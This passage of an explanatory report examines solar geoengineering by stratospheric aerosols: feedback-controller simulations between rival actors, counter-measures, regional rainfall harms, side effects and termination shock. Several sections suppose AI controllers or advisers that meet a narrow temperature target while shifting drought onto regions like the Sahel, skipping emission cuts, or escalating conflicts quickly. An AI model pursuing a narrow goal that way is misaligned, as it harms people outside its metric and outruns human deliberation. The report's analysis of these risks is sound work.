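|---|---|
| One actor cools the Northern Hemisphere from 15°N | Reaches its target in about 20 years; monsoon rain falls by 7% |
| Each cools its own hemisphere, from 15°N and 15°S | Both reach their targets in about 10 years; monsoon unchanged |
| Both cool the whole planet from the equator | Target reached; monsoon rain falls by 2.2% |
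| One cools the north; 30 years later the other sprays at 15°S to restore the monsoon | Both succeed, and the south cools too |
| Both cool the planet, but one stops for 20 years | About 0.5 °C too warm during the break; the other actor does most of the work afterwards |
| Both cool the planet, but they take turns stopping for 10 years | About 1 °C too warm |
| Each cools its own hemisphere, and stops for five years if it gets too cold | Swings of nearly 1 °C; about 0.5 °C too warm |

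When both actors kept spraying, they came close to their goals even though neither knew about the other. Each one's spraying changed the temperature, the other's controller detected the change, and they ended up sharing the work. When one actor stopped for 20 years, the other raised its dose to the maximum and prevented most of the warming that would otherwise have returned. When the first actor resumed, there was little left for it to do. The second could not tell that it could cut back, and kept spraying at almost full capacity for about 30 years.

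The actors who stopped when the planet got too cold were reacting to ordinary year-to-year variation. Their limit was 0.1 °C below the target, and the simulated temperature typically varied by 0.11 °C from one year to the next. Määttänen and colleagues meant them to represent politicians who lose confidence in a programme that is working. They cite Keys and colleagues, who found that natural variability could hide regional cooling for about a decade.

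Steady spraying did well partly because of the choice of goals, since none of the six pairs disagree about how warm the planet should be and nobody tries to warm it. Määttänen and colleagues call the scenarios highly idealised and don't claim they are plausible, but doubt that a more complex model would give qualitatively different answers. Their results also make a machine controller look attractive, because most of the trouble in these runs came from people changing their minds, and a controller doesn't do that after an election. The same steadiness would be a disadvantage if people had good reasons to stop spraying.

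### How other governments could respond

A government that objected could start by negotiating. Määttänen and colleagues describe a proposal in which the actors would agree on a maximum amount of cooling and on how to divide the work, perhaps according to each country's past emissions, and then run their own programmes separately. This needs no central authority after the first agreement. It might work between countries that want similar things, but a country that wanted no cooling would have less to gain.

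An objector could also try to undo the cooling through counter-geoengineering, for example by releasing powerful greenhouse gases that break down quickly. The threat alone might be enough to deter unilateral cooling, because there is little point in paying for cooling that someone else will cancel. A 2018 study from the London School of Economics (LSE) examined this idea. According to the summary on LSE's *Joshua Horton* page, counter-geoengineering would make unilateral cooling less likely, "but not always with benign effects".

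Automatic controllers could escalate a disagreement over temperature. Suppose one country wants the planet 0.5 °C cooler than another does, and the second can release warming gases. If their controllers and their means are equally strong, the temperature will settle halfway between the two targets, so every year one controller will measure the planet as 0.25 °C too warm and the other as 0.25 °C too cold. Because these errors persist, the integral term in both controllers will keep growing. With the gains that Kravitz and colleagues used for sulfur, the first country's annual dose would rise by about 0.4 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide every year, and the second would release enough gas to cancel the added cooling. After twenty years the first country would be spraying about 8 million tonnes more a year with no change in temperature. This would continue until one country ran out of aircraft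 or gas, or gave up.

Releasing warming gases to counter another actor's geoengineering wouldn't restore the old climate. Sunlight affects rainfall more than greenhouse gases do, so a planet with both dimmed sunlight and added warming gases would be at its original temperature but drier on average.

Sabotage might be a cheaper response. A fleet of several hundred specialised aircraft would depend on a few airfields and a steady supply of sulfur, and an attacker could disrupt either. If an automatic controller set the amount of sulfur, an attacker could also falsify its temperature readings. If every reading were 0.2 °C too high, the controller would keep adding sulfur until the false readings matched the target, leaving the planet 0.2 °C too cold. Several organisations keep separate temperature records, so a careful operator should notice the difference.

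The last response is war. Weitzman warned that geoengineering could lead to "outright conflicts" if nobody made rules for it. Attacking the airfields of a nuclear-armed country such as the United States or China would be extremely dangerous. Attacking a weaker state's fleet, or the foreign bases it relied on, would be less dangerous.

### Cooperation or rivalry?

Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, thinks the fear of states acting alone is largely misplaced. He argues that the interests and constraints states would face are more likely to lead them to cooperate, and that worry about "rogue" states has held back useful research and discussion.

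The practical details mostly support Horton's view if a state wants to lower the temperature. It would have to run flights for decades without a break, and other countries could deny it bases, parts and trade, or cancel its cooling, so their consent would be very valuable. In later work with Smith and Keith, Horton leaves more room for unilateral action, at least by the two superpowers.

Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, point out that models showing good outcomes assume at least a century of cooperation, at a time when nuclear arms control agreements have collapsed. They think researchers should treat rivalry as normal, not as the work of an occasional rogue. They note that a British security think tank has suggested Russia might spray aerosols to cause political disruption, and that members of the US Congress have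 often asked whether rival powers are studying the technology rather than whether it would help the climate.

Geoengineering researchers often say that aerosols would make a poor weapon, because nobody can aim them at one country and they would also affect whoever used them. Möller and Young reply that biological weapons and landmines are also indiscriminate, and that states can coerce others just by threatening to use a technology or to withhold it. They cite interviews by Corry and colleagues in which national security professionals compared solar geoengineering with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and worried about who could detect it and prove who was responsible. The interviews are good evidence of how security officials would talk about a programme, but weaker evidence that any government plans to use one as a weapon, since imagining threats is part of the interviewees' job.

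Lazard's collection for the Carnegie Endowment uses public information to infer what particular states and industries want. Its introduction describes these interests as "inchoate but evolving quickly", so they could still develop in either direction.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a state would want. A state that wanted cooling would need other countries to tolerate it for decades, which supports Horton, but one that wanted leverage could get it without anyone's consent, from a short programme or even a credible threat. In the simulations, one actor that sprayed only at 15°N, with no hostile purpose, reduced monsoon rain by 7 per cent, which suggests that such a threat could be serious.

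### What changes when an AI advises or acts

An AI adviser could shorten the time between a crisis and a decision. Möller and Young describe Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose satellite system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. The cause was later found to be sunlight reflected from high clouds. A procedure without a person in his position would have sent the warning up the chain.

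Aerosols work much more slowly than missiles, and building the aircraft would take years, so other governments would have time to notice and object. Once a fleet existed, if two governments' AI systems each recommended a quick response to the other's doses, sanctions or cyberattacks, the conflict could escalate before their leaders had discussed what the other side meant. The systems used to decide how to retaliate would be more of a problem than a controller that adjusted the aerosol dose once a year.

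Agreement among advisers would also become easier to misread. If ten independent advisers were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, all ten would be wrong together once in ten billion cases, whereas ten copies of one model with the same error rate would be wrong together once in ten. A cabinet might feel reassured that nine other governments had received the same advice, even though all ten had consulted the same model.

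Leaders who didn't like the advice could look for a different answer. Möller and Young describe how governments in the Covid pandemic could look for scientists who supported policies they had already chosen. Asking a chatbot the same question in several ways is much quicker. An AI might therefore give a leader false confidence in a bad decision even if its average answer was sensible.

Blame would be the hardest problem to settle. Suppose the world has 40 farming regions and each has a serious drought about once every 20 years. On average, two regions will have one each year with or without aerosols, and their governments could blame whoever released the aerosols. Wagner and Weitzman say it may be impossible to show which events a given intervention caused. Some climatologists blamed the Pinatubo eruption for flooding along the Mississippi in 1993 and for droughts in sub-Saharan Africa.

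In the simulated monsoon, rainfall typically varied by 10 per cent from year to year, and the single actor at 15°N reduced it by 7 per cent. Using the same formula as for temperature, detecting that reduction would take about 16 years of data before the spraying and 16 years after. Detecting the 2.2 per cent reduction from two actors at the equator would take about 165 years of data on each side. Climate models can't replace these data because, according to Lazard's introduction, some predict more rainfall and others less in some regions.

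An AI operator could keep a complete record of every dose and the reason for it. This would help establish who had released what, but not what the weather would have been otherwise. If the system was a neural network that nobody could fully interpret, its owner would also find it hard to prove that it hadn't shifted rainfall on purpose.

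## Who could be harmed while the target is met?

In Määttänen's simulations, the single actor at 15°N met its own temperature goal but reduced Indian monsoon rain by 7 per cent. A programme with a global target can cause similar losses, because a global average can stay constant while regions change in opposite directions.

In this example, a planet has two regions, A and B, of equal size and population. Greenhouse gases are on course to warm the planet by 3 °C, and the operator's target is 1.5 °C. The numbers below are invented, but they follow patterns that climate models produce.

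| | Warming in A | Warming in B | Average warming | Yearly rain in A | Yearly rain in B | Average rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.3 °C | 1.1 °C | 1.2 °C | 600 mm | 600 mm | 600 mm |
| No aerosols | 3.2 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.0 °C | 540 mm | 690 mm | 615 mm |
| Even haze | 1.6 °C | 1.4 °C | 1.5 °C | 580 mm | 610 mm | 595 mm |
| Haze mostly over A | 0.9 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.5 °C | 420 mm | 770 mm | 595 mm |

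Both programmes hit the target exactly, so the simple formula J gives each a perfect score of zero. They also produce the same average rainfall. But the lopsided haze cuts region A's rain by 30 per cent, which would ruin many of its farmers, and raises region B's by 28 per cent, probably causing floods.

The even haze leaves region A with 20 millimetres less rain than today but 40 more than it would get without aerosols, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the programme has harmed it.

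### Less sunlight, less rain

Sunlight supplies much of the energy that evaporates water from the sea and soil, and that water falls again as rain. Carbon dioxide warms the surface, which increases evaporation, but it also traps heat in the air, which slightly suppresses rainfall. Dimming the sun reduces rainfall too, and it has no comparable effect in the air to offset part of the loss.

As a rule of thumb, global rainfall in models rises by about 1.5 per cent for each degree of greenhouse warming and falls by about 2.4 per cent for each degree of cooling from dimmed sunlight. If greenhouse gases add 3 °C and aerosols remove 1.5 °C, rainfall ends up 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9 per cent above its pre-industrial level. Limiting warming to the same 1.5 °C by cutting emissions would leave rainfall about 2.3 per cent above that level. The Royal Society concludes that SAI can't balance average temperature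 and average rainfall at the same time.

After Pinatubo erupted in 1991, rainfall and evaporation over land decreased and rivers carried less water. Models reproduce this slowdown of the water cycle both for eruptions and for steady aerosol injection. Most places could tolerate a one or two per cent change in rainfall if it were spread evenly, so the larger danger is that rainfall shifts from some regions to others.

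### Cooling only one hemisphere

The tropical rain belt, a band of heavy rain near the equator, moves north and south with the seasons and brings much of the monsoon rain. If one hemisphere cools more than the other, the belt shifts towards the warmer one. About 60 per cent of the world's people live in the monsoon regions of the Northern Hemisphere, and in India and West Africa the summer monsoon delivers around 80 per cent of the year's rain.

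The clearest example of the danger is the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (Haywood, Jones and colleagues, 2013) starts from the drought of the 1970s to 1990s, which killed up to 250,000 people and created 10 million refugees. It removes the slow trends from rainfall records for 1900 to 2010 and finds that three of the four driest summers (1913, 1983 and 1984) followed the eruptions of Katmai in Alaska in 1912 and El Chichón in Mexico in 1982, which put most of their aerosol in the Northern Hemisphere. Agung in 1963, which mostly affected the Southern Hemisphere, and Pinatubo, which affected both, had no such effect.

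Two eruptions are limited evidence, and an El Niño coincided with the second, so the researchers also used a climate model from Britain's Met Office. In ten runs they reproduced El Chichón's haze, and in another ten they flipped it so that most lay in the south. The northern haze reduced Sahel rainfall by as much as 13 millimetres a month at the height of the monsoon. The southern haze had a weaker effect, mostly within the range of natural variation.

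They then simulated a cooling programme. Greenhouse gases followed a mid-range scenario, and from 2020 to 2070 the model released 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year into only one hemisphere. About 85 per cent of the resulting haze stayed there.

| Programme | Global cooling | Years out of 50 with below-normal Sahel rain | Plant growth in the Sahel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11 | Used for comparison |
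| Northern Hemisphere only | 0.7–0.8 °C | 44 | Falls by 60–100% |
| Southern Hemisphere only | 0.7–0.8 °C | 1 | Rises by more than 100% |

The two programmes cool the planet by about the same amount. Under the northern programme, the rain belt's northern edge retreats by around 500 kilometres, and parts of Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan lose most or all of their plant growth. The Royal Society thinks this would probably make those areas uninhabitable. The southern programme makes the Sahel greener, but north-eastern Brazil loses rain and vegetation.

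This result comes from a single model. The model's Sahel rainfall responds less strongly to sea temperatures than real rainfall does, so Jim Haywood and colleagues think it is more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it. Haywood was also a lead author of the Royal Society review, according to the University of Exeter, where he works, so the two sources aren't fully independent. But the basic mechanism has wider support, and other researchers who simulated balanced programmes found much smaller changes in the Sahel. *Stratospheric aerosols and their impact on Sahelian rainfall*, a 2013 summary of the work, warns against injecting into either hemisphere alone and says that even balanced schemes leave regional "winners and losers".

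A northern programme is also the easiest for most governments to run. Nine of the ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically capable lie wholly or mainly north of the equator, and a state that couldn't get airfields in the south might go ahead without them. A controller that also tracked T₁, the temperature difference between north and south, would detect the imbalance, but correcting it would require spraying less in the north or finding somewhere to spray in the south.

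### Hurricanes and the Amazon

Warmer seas supply more energy to tropical storms, and in models a global SAI programme consistently makes the storms less intense. The Royal Society, citing Jones and colleagues (2017), reports that injecting only in the Northern Hemisphere reduces the number of North Atlantic storms, while injecting only in the Southern Hemisphere increases it compared with a global programme.

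Together with the Sahel results, this creates a direct conflict of interests. The northern programme would protect Caribbean and American coasts from some hurricanes while drying out the Sahel, and the southern one would do the reverse. A government on those coasts could therefore prefer the northern programme, which does the most damage in Africa, even if it had no wish to hurt anyone there.

The Royal Society also warns of dieback in the Amazon rainforest, but from brightening clouds over the south-east Atlantic rather than from SAI. In several models, this brightening cools the sea there, dries out the Amazon and sharply reduces plant growth. The one study the Royal Society cites on SAI's effect on the Amazon, by Parry and colleagues (2025), projects that the forest would grow better than under continued warming. An AI system free to use any method of reflecting sunlight could still pick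 the Atlantic clouds, because they are among the easiest to brighten. Researchers have since left them out of their simulated programmes.

### Warming the stratosphere

The haze cools the ground but warms the stratosphere, because the droplets absorb some sunlight and some of the heat rising from below. If aircraft release the gas near the equator, the tropical stratosphere warms most. The larger temperature contrast with the pole strengthens the winds that circle the Arctic in winter. This shifts Atlantic storms north, making winters wetter in northern Europe and drier in southern Europe. Jones and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in all six models they compared. Most of northern Europe's exceptionally damaging winter floods already occur when Atlantic winds produce this pattern.

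In two models, injecting at 30 or 60 degrees north and south greatly reduced this warming. In early simulations, equatorial injection also reduced rainfall around the equator.

A system that considered only temperature and cost could still choose to inject aerosols at the equator. Aerosols released there stay up longer and are exposed to more sunlight, so each tonne can cool the planet slightly more. Models suggest that injecting at 30 degrees is nearly as efficient, so the saving would be small, but the system would take any saving unless its goal included a reason not to.

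### Ozone and acid rain

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that harms people, animals and plants. It is recovering because countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, and scientists expect a full recovery by about the middle of the century.

Sulfate droplets would provide surfaces on which leftover chlorine compounds and similar chemicals destroy ozone faster. This effect should weaken as those chemicals disappear, so a programme that began in 2060 would do less damage than the same programme in 2030. The aerosols would also warm the stratosphere, which would change its chemistry and winds for as long as the spraying continued. The main risk in the models is a delay in the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The Royal Society has limited confidence in these results because the models simplify stratospheric chemistry.

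Acid rain looks like a smaller problem. One degree of cooling would need roughly a tenth or less of the 140 to 160 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide that people emitted each year in the 1980s. But the sulfur would fall much more evenly than pollution does, so some would land in remote places that have received very little until now. The Royal Society expects no significant harm to ecosystems from about one degree of cooling, but says a larger programme would need a new assessment.

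### What the cooling would prevent

SAI would also prevent a great deal of harm. Researchers usually measure this by comparing two worlds with the same greenhouse gases, one with aerosols and one without.

In Kounta's 2026 simulations, the stricter target made marine heatwaves 75 per cent less intense and 80 per cent shorter, one of the largest benefits. But meeting it took up to 22 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year. That is above the Royal Society's range for one degree of cooling, so the Society's reassurance about acid rain doesn't cover it.

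With SAI, the Amazon, southern Africa, Australia, the Mediterranean and North America have fewer days of moderate to extreme fire risk. Extreme rainfall becomes less common. Permafrost thaws less, which keeps more carbon and methane in the ground, although refreezing the soil later wouldn't recapture what had already escaped. SAI might also prevent part of the expected weakening of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, depending on where aircraft released the gas.

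Meeting the temperature target would only partly limit sea-level rise. If warming reaches 3 °C by 2100, seas are projected to rise by about 0.6 metres this century and by 4 to 10 metres over two thousand years. Cooling the surface would make seawater expand less and reduce melting on top of glaciers. But the large ice sheets depend more on the temperature of the deep ocean, which responds slowly, so they could keep losing ice for decades even with the global temperature on target.

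The evidence on food is mixed but mostly favourable. Heat lowers crop yields and extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, so a cooled world with a lot of carbon dioxide could be quite good for farming. Compared with unabated warming, simulations show more maize and almost no change in rice in China, and more wheat in India. Scattered light helps forests because it reaches leaves that would otherwise be in shade, but Proctor and colleagues (2018) found, using measurements made after volcanic eruptions, that the change in light harmed crops. The Royal Society expects no significant fall in global crop production. But that is another global average, and a farmer whose rain had failed would still need money to buy food grown elsewhere.

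### Harm compared with what?

Much of the dispute over SAI depends on the choice of baseline. If greenhouse gases add 3 °C of warming and aerosols remove half of it, the rainfall rule of thumb gives four answers for different baselines.

| Compared with | Change in global rainfall |
|---|---|
| The pre-industrial climate | +0.9% |
| Today's climate | −1.0% |
| 1.5 °C of warming reached by cutting emissions | −1.4% |
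| 3 °C of warming with no aerosols | −3.6% |

The detailed simulation by Kravitz and colleagues produced changes in the same direction as those in the first two rows. The bottom row has the biggest decrease, but it is the hardest to call a harm because some of the lost rain would have fallen in destructive downpours.

In the two-region example, the even haze leaves region B with 80 millimetres less rain than it would get without aerosols, so B loses a lot by that standard. Yet B gets slightly more rain than today, and its people might not notice any change. People in region A would notice that they had less rain than before, but they would have to rely on a climate model to know that they would have had even less without the programme.

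The choice of comparison can reverse a finding, as research on wildfires shows. Some researchers, including Müller and colleagues (2024), have concluded that SAI could increase the risk of fire. They compared a world cooled by SAI but still high in carbon dioxide with one where countries had cut emissions heavily. The Royal Society says this is the wrong comparison for weighing the risks of SAI against those of climate change, and that the work has been heavily criticized.

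That criticism is fair if emissions will be high whatever happens, because the heavily mitigated world is then not an option. It is weaker if governments stop cutting emissions because of the aerosols. A system that minimised temperature error and cost would skip the cuts even though the mitigated world was an option. Both comparisons are useful if people say which question they are answering.

Designers of AI controllers also have to choose a baseline, whether or not they discuss it. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed scoring their system against the pre-industrial climate, and Quan and colleagues scored theirs against the present one. A system would earn no credit under either reward for sparing a region from a worse future. If the designers switched to a future without geoengineering as the baseline, the system could earn credit for almost any result, because even a careless programme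 might improve on a 3 °C world in most places. The comparison would also depend on a simulated world that nobody could check.

Harding and colleagues found that cooling saves lives mostly in hot, poor regions. That may be a good reason to go ahead, since poorer countries have done the least to cause the warming. But weighing those lives against extra deaths elsewhere is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from a temperature target.

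### How far the models disagree

Climate models consistently show that aerosols cool the planet, that they reduce rainfall more per degree of cooling than cutting greenhouse gases would, and that cooling one hemisphere shifts the rain belt away from it. The results differ on the size of these effects and especially on where they occur.

The cooling from a given tonnage is uncertain by about a factor of two, whereas scientists know the forcing from today's carbon dioxide to within about 12 per cent. The Royal Society's range is 8 to 16 million tonnes per degree of cooling. In Haywood's model, 5 million tonnes cooled the planet by 0.7 to 0.8 °C, or about 6.7 million tonnes per degree, which is below that range.

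A feedback controller can handle much of this uncertainty by adding sulfur until the temperature is right. But side effects such as ozone loss and acid rain depend on the amount of sulfur. If the planet turned out to need 16 million tonnes per degree instead of 8, the controller would double the dose and still meet the temperature target.

Regional rainfall is a deeper problem because feedback on temperature doesn't correct it. Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a British and an American climate model with the same goals of holding warming at 1.5 °C and keeping the temperature differences between hemispheres and between the poles and the equator roughly constant. Both simulations nearly met these goals, but their maps of rainfall change still differed considerably. Projections of rainfall over tropical land differ between models even without aerosols, so adding aerosols is unlikely to make them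 match.

Better computers would help somewhat. Climate models usually divide the surface into squares roughly 100 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent individual storms or valleys. Versions with one-kilometre squares exist, but nobody has enough computing power to run them repeatedly over many decades. Relatively few models have simulated aerosol programmes.

Even with a perfect model, local temperatures would still depend partly on chance. Keys and colleagues (2022) simulated the same programme several times, changing only the natural variability. Over the first ten years of spraying, Beijing warmed in some runs, held steady in one and cooled in another. A government might therefore blame the programme for warming, or credit it for cooling, that was due to chance.

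The Royal Society accepts that aerosols could make some regional changes worse and says it is uncertain which regions would suffer. That uncertainty makes it difficult to arrange compensation in advance or to ask the people who would be harmed for their consent.

### What a temperature target leaves out

An AI system given only a global temperature target would not take any of these side effects into account. Rainfall could shift away from the Sahel, floods in northern Europe could get worse and the ozone hole could take longer to close, and the system's error would still be close to zero. It would also ignore benefits such as fewer fires and milder marine heatwaves, and would give them up if a different programme hit the target more cheaply.

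Engineers could add rainfall and ozone to the goal, since both can be measured at least roughly. Harm to species and ecosystems would be much harder to include. Plants and animals also respond to how fast conditions change, so a programme that started too abruptly could harm them even if it moved the climate in a helpful direction. A sudden stop would probably be worse. Dimmer light could change the depths at which ocean plankton grow, and the water would keep becoming more acidic whatever its temperature.

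The Royal Society says there has been little research on ecosystems and that scientists still haven't adequately addressed many concerns from early studies. Most of the results it reports are for total plant growth, which rises in most simulations. Total growth is a poor measure of ecosystem health because it could rise even in a region where a few fast-growing species replaced many rare ones. Protecting the rare species would require knowing which ones the programme threatened and how much cooling, dimming or lost rain each could survive, and nobody has done that work for most species.

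## What happens if the cooling suddenly stops?

If a programme has held warming at 1.5 °C for several decades while greenhouse gases kept building up, and the aircraft then stop flying, almost nothing happens for the first few weeks. Then the haze of particles thins, more sunlight reaches the ground, and the warming it had been offsetting begins to appear.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, call a stop a termination shock only if the programme was producing a lot of cooling, ended suddenly, and nobody restarted it for many months or longer. A month after the programme stopped, about 92 per cent of the haze would remain, and it would take more than eight months to fall by half. The warming effect of carbon dioxide would be as strong as before.

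### A simple model of the rebound

A model that treats the whole climate as a single box of water can show how fast the warming would return:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming since the spraying stopped. C is the heat capacity, here 8 watt-years per square metre per degree. F is the forcing that the haze was cancelling, here 2 W/m². λ is the extra heat the Earth sends to space for each degree it warms, here 1.2 W/m² per degree. The solution is

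T(t) = (F/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/C))

When the cooling stops, T is zero and the planet starts warming at 2/8 = 0.25 °C a year, about as much as it warms in a decade today. As it warms, it loses more heat, so the warming slows and ends at 2/1.2 = 1.67 °C.

The first column of results ignores the time the particles take to fall out of the atmosphere, and the second includes it. The third repeats the first for a small programme that offsets only 0.4 W/m² of forcing.

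| Years after the stop | 2 W/m², haze gone at once | 2 W/m², haze fades over a year or two | 0.4 W/m², haze gone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 °C | 0.09 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 2 | 0.43 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.09 °C |
| 5 | 0.88 °C | 0.74 °C | 0.18 °C |
| 10 | 1.30 °C | 1.23 °C | 0.26 °C |
| 30 | 1.65 °C | 1.64 °C | 0.33 °C |

The large programme's rebound is about 1.3 °C over ten years, five times the present rate of warming, and further emissions would add to it. The small programme's rebound is 0.26 °C, which would roughly double the present rate for a decade. That would be harmful, but governments already have to plan for warming rates in that range.

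A single-box model is too simple because it leaves out the deep ocean, which keeps absorbing heat long after a sudden change in forcing. In detailed models, according to Parker and Irvine, about a quarter of the final warming appears within a year of such a change, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. At that pace, ending the large programme would cause about 0.8 °C of warming in the first ten years, still more than three times the present rate of warming.

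Parker and Irvine suggest that termination shock becomes possible once a programme is hiding a few tenths of a degree of warming. An operator could stop a larger programme safely by reducing the dose slowly. To limit the extra warming to 0.2 °C a decade, the operator would need 50 years for each degree, so phasing out a programme that hides more than 1.6 °C would take more than 80 years.

### What climate models show

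*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models running the same experiment. Carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year for 50 years while the models dimmed the sun to compensate, and then the dimming stopped. That increase in carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 2.7 W/m², a third more than in the box model.

In all the models, global temperature rose rapidly, rainfall increased and sea ice shrank, but the change in plant growth varied from model to model. The simulated changes are somewhat too fast in the first year or two, because the experiment returns a dimmed sun to full strength at once, whereas a haze would clear gradually.

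*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (2014) is closer to a real programme because it simulates aerosols and lets emissions continue. It reports abrupt, sustained warming over most land areas, well outside the twentieth-century range. Other simulations have produced about 2 °C of warming in a decade. The box model would warm that fast only if geoengineering had been offsetting about 3 W/m² of forcing.

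These tests are deliberately severe. Parker and Irvine complain that most studies assume very high emissions, enough cooling to cancel all further warming, and then an instant and permanent stop. Such a test produces a clear signal, but it doesn't show how likely a stop is.

The size of the rebound would also be hard to predict. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) quotes four climate scientists who say that, after ten years of the same injection, models produce anything from less than 1 °C of cooling to as much as 3 °C. A feedback controller can hit its target despite this uncertainty, but its operator could only estimate how much warming the haze was hiding, because no one can measure the temperature of a world without it.

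### How fast species would have to move

Plants and animals can sometimes survive warming by moving to cooler places. The speed they need is the yearly warming divided by the temperature change per kilometre. If the climate warms by 0.13 °C a year and the temperature falls by 0.01 °C per kilometre towards the pole, a species has to move 13 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature. On a mountainside, it would only have to climb about 20 metres a year.

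Christopher Trisos and his colleagues used this measure to study a sudden stop. They took a moderate emissions scenario and added 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year from 2020 until 2070. In the ten years after the stop, the typical speed needed was about 10 kilometres a year on land and 13 in the ocean. Trisos writes in his summary for the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity* that this is almost three times as fast as in the same scenario without geoengineering, and would probably drive many species to extinction.

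For comparison, animals that have already moved in response to warming have averaged about 1.7 kilometres a year. In the regions richest in mammals, keeping up with the climate would require moving faster than 93 per cent of mammal species typically spread. Amphibians would probably do worse, because they move more slowly and most live in places that would warm unusually fast for their terrain. On 29 per cent of land, temperature and rainfall zones would also move in widely different directions and at least twice as fast as without geoengineering, so a species there could not follow both its preferred temperature and its preferred rainfall.

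The study measures how fast climates would move and doesn't count how many species would die out. Some species could survive a few bad decades where they are. Trisos also points out that the results don't show that every form of solar geoengineering would harm wildlife, since the cooling could help ecosystems threatened by heat.

The dose in this experiment was fairly small. The Royal Society estimates that 5 million tonnes a year would offset only 0.3 to 0.6 °C of warming, although some models show more cooling. Parker and Irvine think termination shock first becomes a concern at about this much cooling, so stopping a programme of this size might be dangerous for wildlife even if it were fairly safe for people.

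### When another disaster stops the planes

A government that understood this would have strong reason to keep spraying. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) therefore ask in *Double Catastrophe* what would happen if a pandemic or nuclear war left society unable to continue.

The result depends on how many countries could run the programme. If only one could, a local collapse would be enough to stop it, but the rest of the world would still be functioning, so other countries could start their own spraying, even if they disliked the idea, and phase it out gradually. If many countries could do it, only a global disaster would stop the cooling for long, and the warming would hit people who had just lost most of what they relied on. Baum and colleagues think that neither the First World War combined with the 1918 flu nor the Second World War would have been a large enough disaster to do this, because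 both left major industrial countries intact.

Baum and colleagues use the example of a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity and ends long-distance trade. The survivors live in isolated farming regions and run out of fertiliser and fuel, so they go back to working by hand. People have lived like that for most of history, but in this scenario the temperature also rises by several degrees in a decade. A few days of extreme heat while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest. Farmers no longer have climate forecasts to tell them what to plant, and the right seeds may be on another continent. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, most obviously through a worldwide failure of food supplies.

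A nuclear war could make the swing in temperature larger. Smoke from burning cities would cool the planet further while the aerosols were still up. Both would then clear, so survivors could face a severe cold spell followed by rapid warming.

Baum and colleagues suggest judging SAI by whether it lowers the total chance that advanced civilisation ends permanently. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a global collapse during the programme, and the sudden warming raised the survivors' chance of never recovering from 5 to 10 per cent, SAI would add half a percentage point to the total risk. By this test, it would still be worth using if it reduced the risk from climate change itself by more than half a point. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. SAI may also do better on this test than the example suggests, because a society it had protected from decades of warming might be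 in better shape when the disaster arrived.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, look at the problem more broadly. They define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10 to 25 per cent of the world's people and disrupt at least one system that the whole world relies on. They consider four ways SAI could add to such risks:

- It could cause an ecological catastrophe directly. Tang and Kemp found no known mechanism for this, although they can't exclude one.
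- It could trigger or worsen another disaster. They think it could plausibly contribute to a large war, but is much more likely to worsen a catastrophe that has some other cause.
- It could put extra strain on farming, health and international politics. The effects they found look modest but are poorly studied.
- It could create a danger that stays hidden until something else goes wrong. They consider this the most serious of the four, and termination shock is the main example.

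### The case that a lasting stop is unlikely

Parker and Irvine accept that a termination shock would be very damaging, but they think it would be fairly easy to prevent. The haze fades slowly and the oceans take time to warm, so operators would have several months to start spraying again. The box model supports this, showing only about 0.03 °C of warming six months after the stop. With the faster early warming seen in detailed models, the figure would be around 0.08 °C, still less than the ordinary year-to-year variation.

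A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so a physical attack would be unlikely to disable them all. If several countries also kept spare aircraft, one of those countries could take over. Countries already pay for duplicates of other important systems. Europe, China and Russia, for example, built their own satellite navigation systems even though they could use the American one.

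Cost is unlikely to prevent a restart. Parker and Irvine assume that restarting would cost $50 billion in the first year. The combined output of the world's 20 largest economies would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before this exceeded 1 per cent of what remained. The First World War and the 1918 flu together reduced Europe's output by 13 per cent, and the Second World War by 21 per cent. Parker and Irvine's estimate may be low, but using Physics World's figure of $43 billion a year per degree for the large programme in the box model only lowers the required fall to about 88 per cent.

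Politics would not easily cause a lasting stop either. Opponents who won an election in one country could ground that country's aircraft, but to end the cooling they would have to force every other capable country to stop too. Parker and Irvine think most opponents would prefer a gradual phase-out, just as opponents of a nuclear power station wouldn't want it closed by a meltdown.

Tang and Kemp reply that this is too much to expect of governments. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of Covid vaccine would have been worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. Countries and companies also tend to cut spare capacity to save money. And governments are most likely to turn to SAI in an emergency, when there is a lot of warming to mask and cooperation is already poor.

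The spare aircraft are the weakest part of Parker and Irvine's argument. Designing and building a suitable fleet could take two decades, so nobody could create one in the months after a disaster. The planes, trained crews and sulfur would have to be ready beforehand, and each country would be tempted to let another pay for them.

### Which disasters would be too much?

The table applies Parker and Irvine's argument to several kinds of disaster. The answers are judgements based on the two papers and assume that at least two countries have kept spare aircraft.

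| Event | Would the spraying stop? | Could someone restart it within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a few airfields | Only partly | Yes |
| War or economic collapse in one region | Perhaps | Yes, from another region |
| Cyberattack on the whole fleet | Perhaps | Probably, if crews can fly without the software |
| Severe solar storm | Probably | Uncertain |
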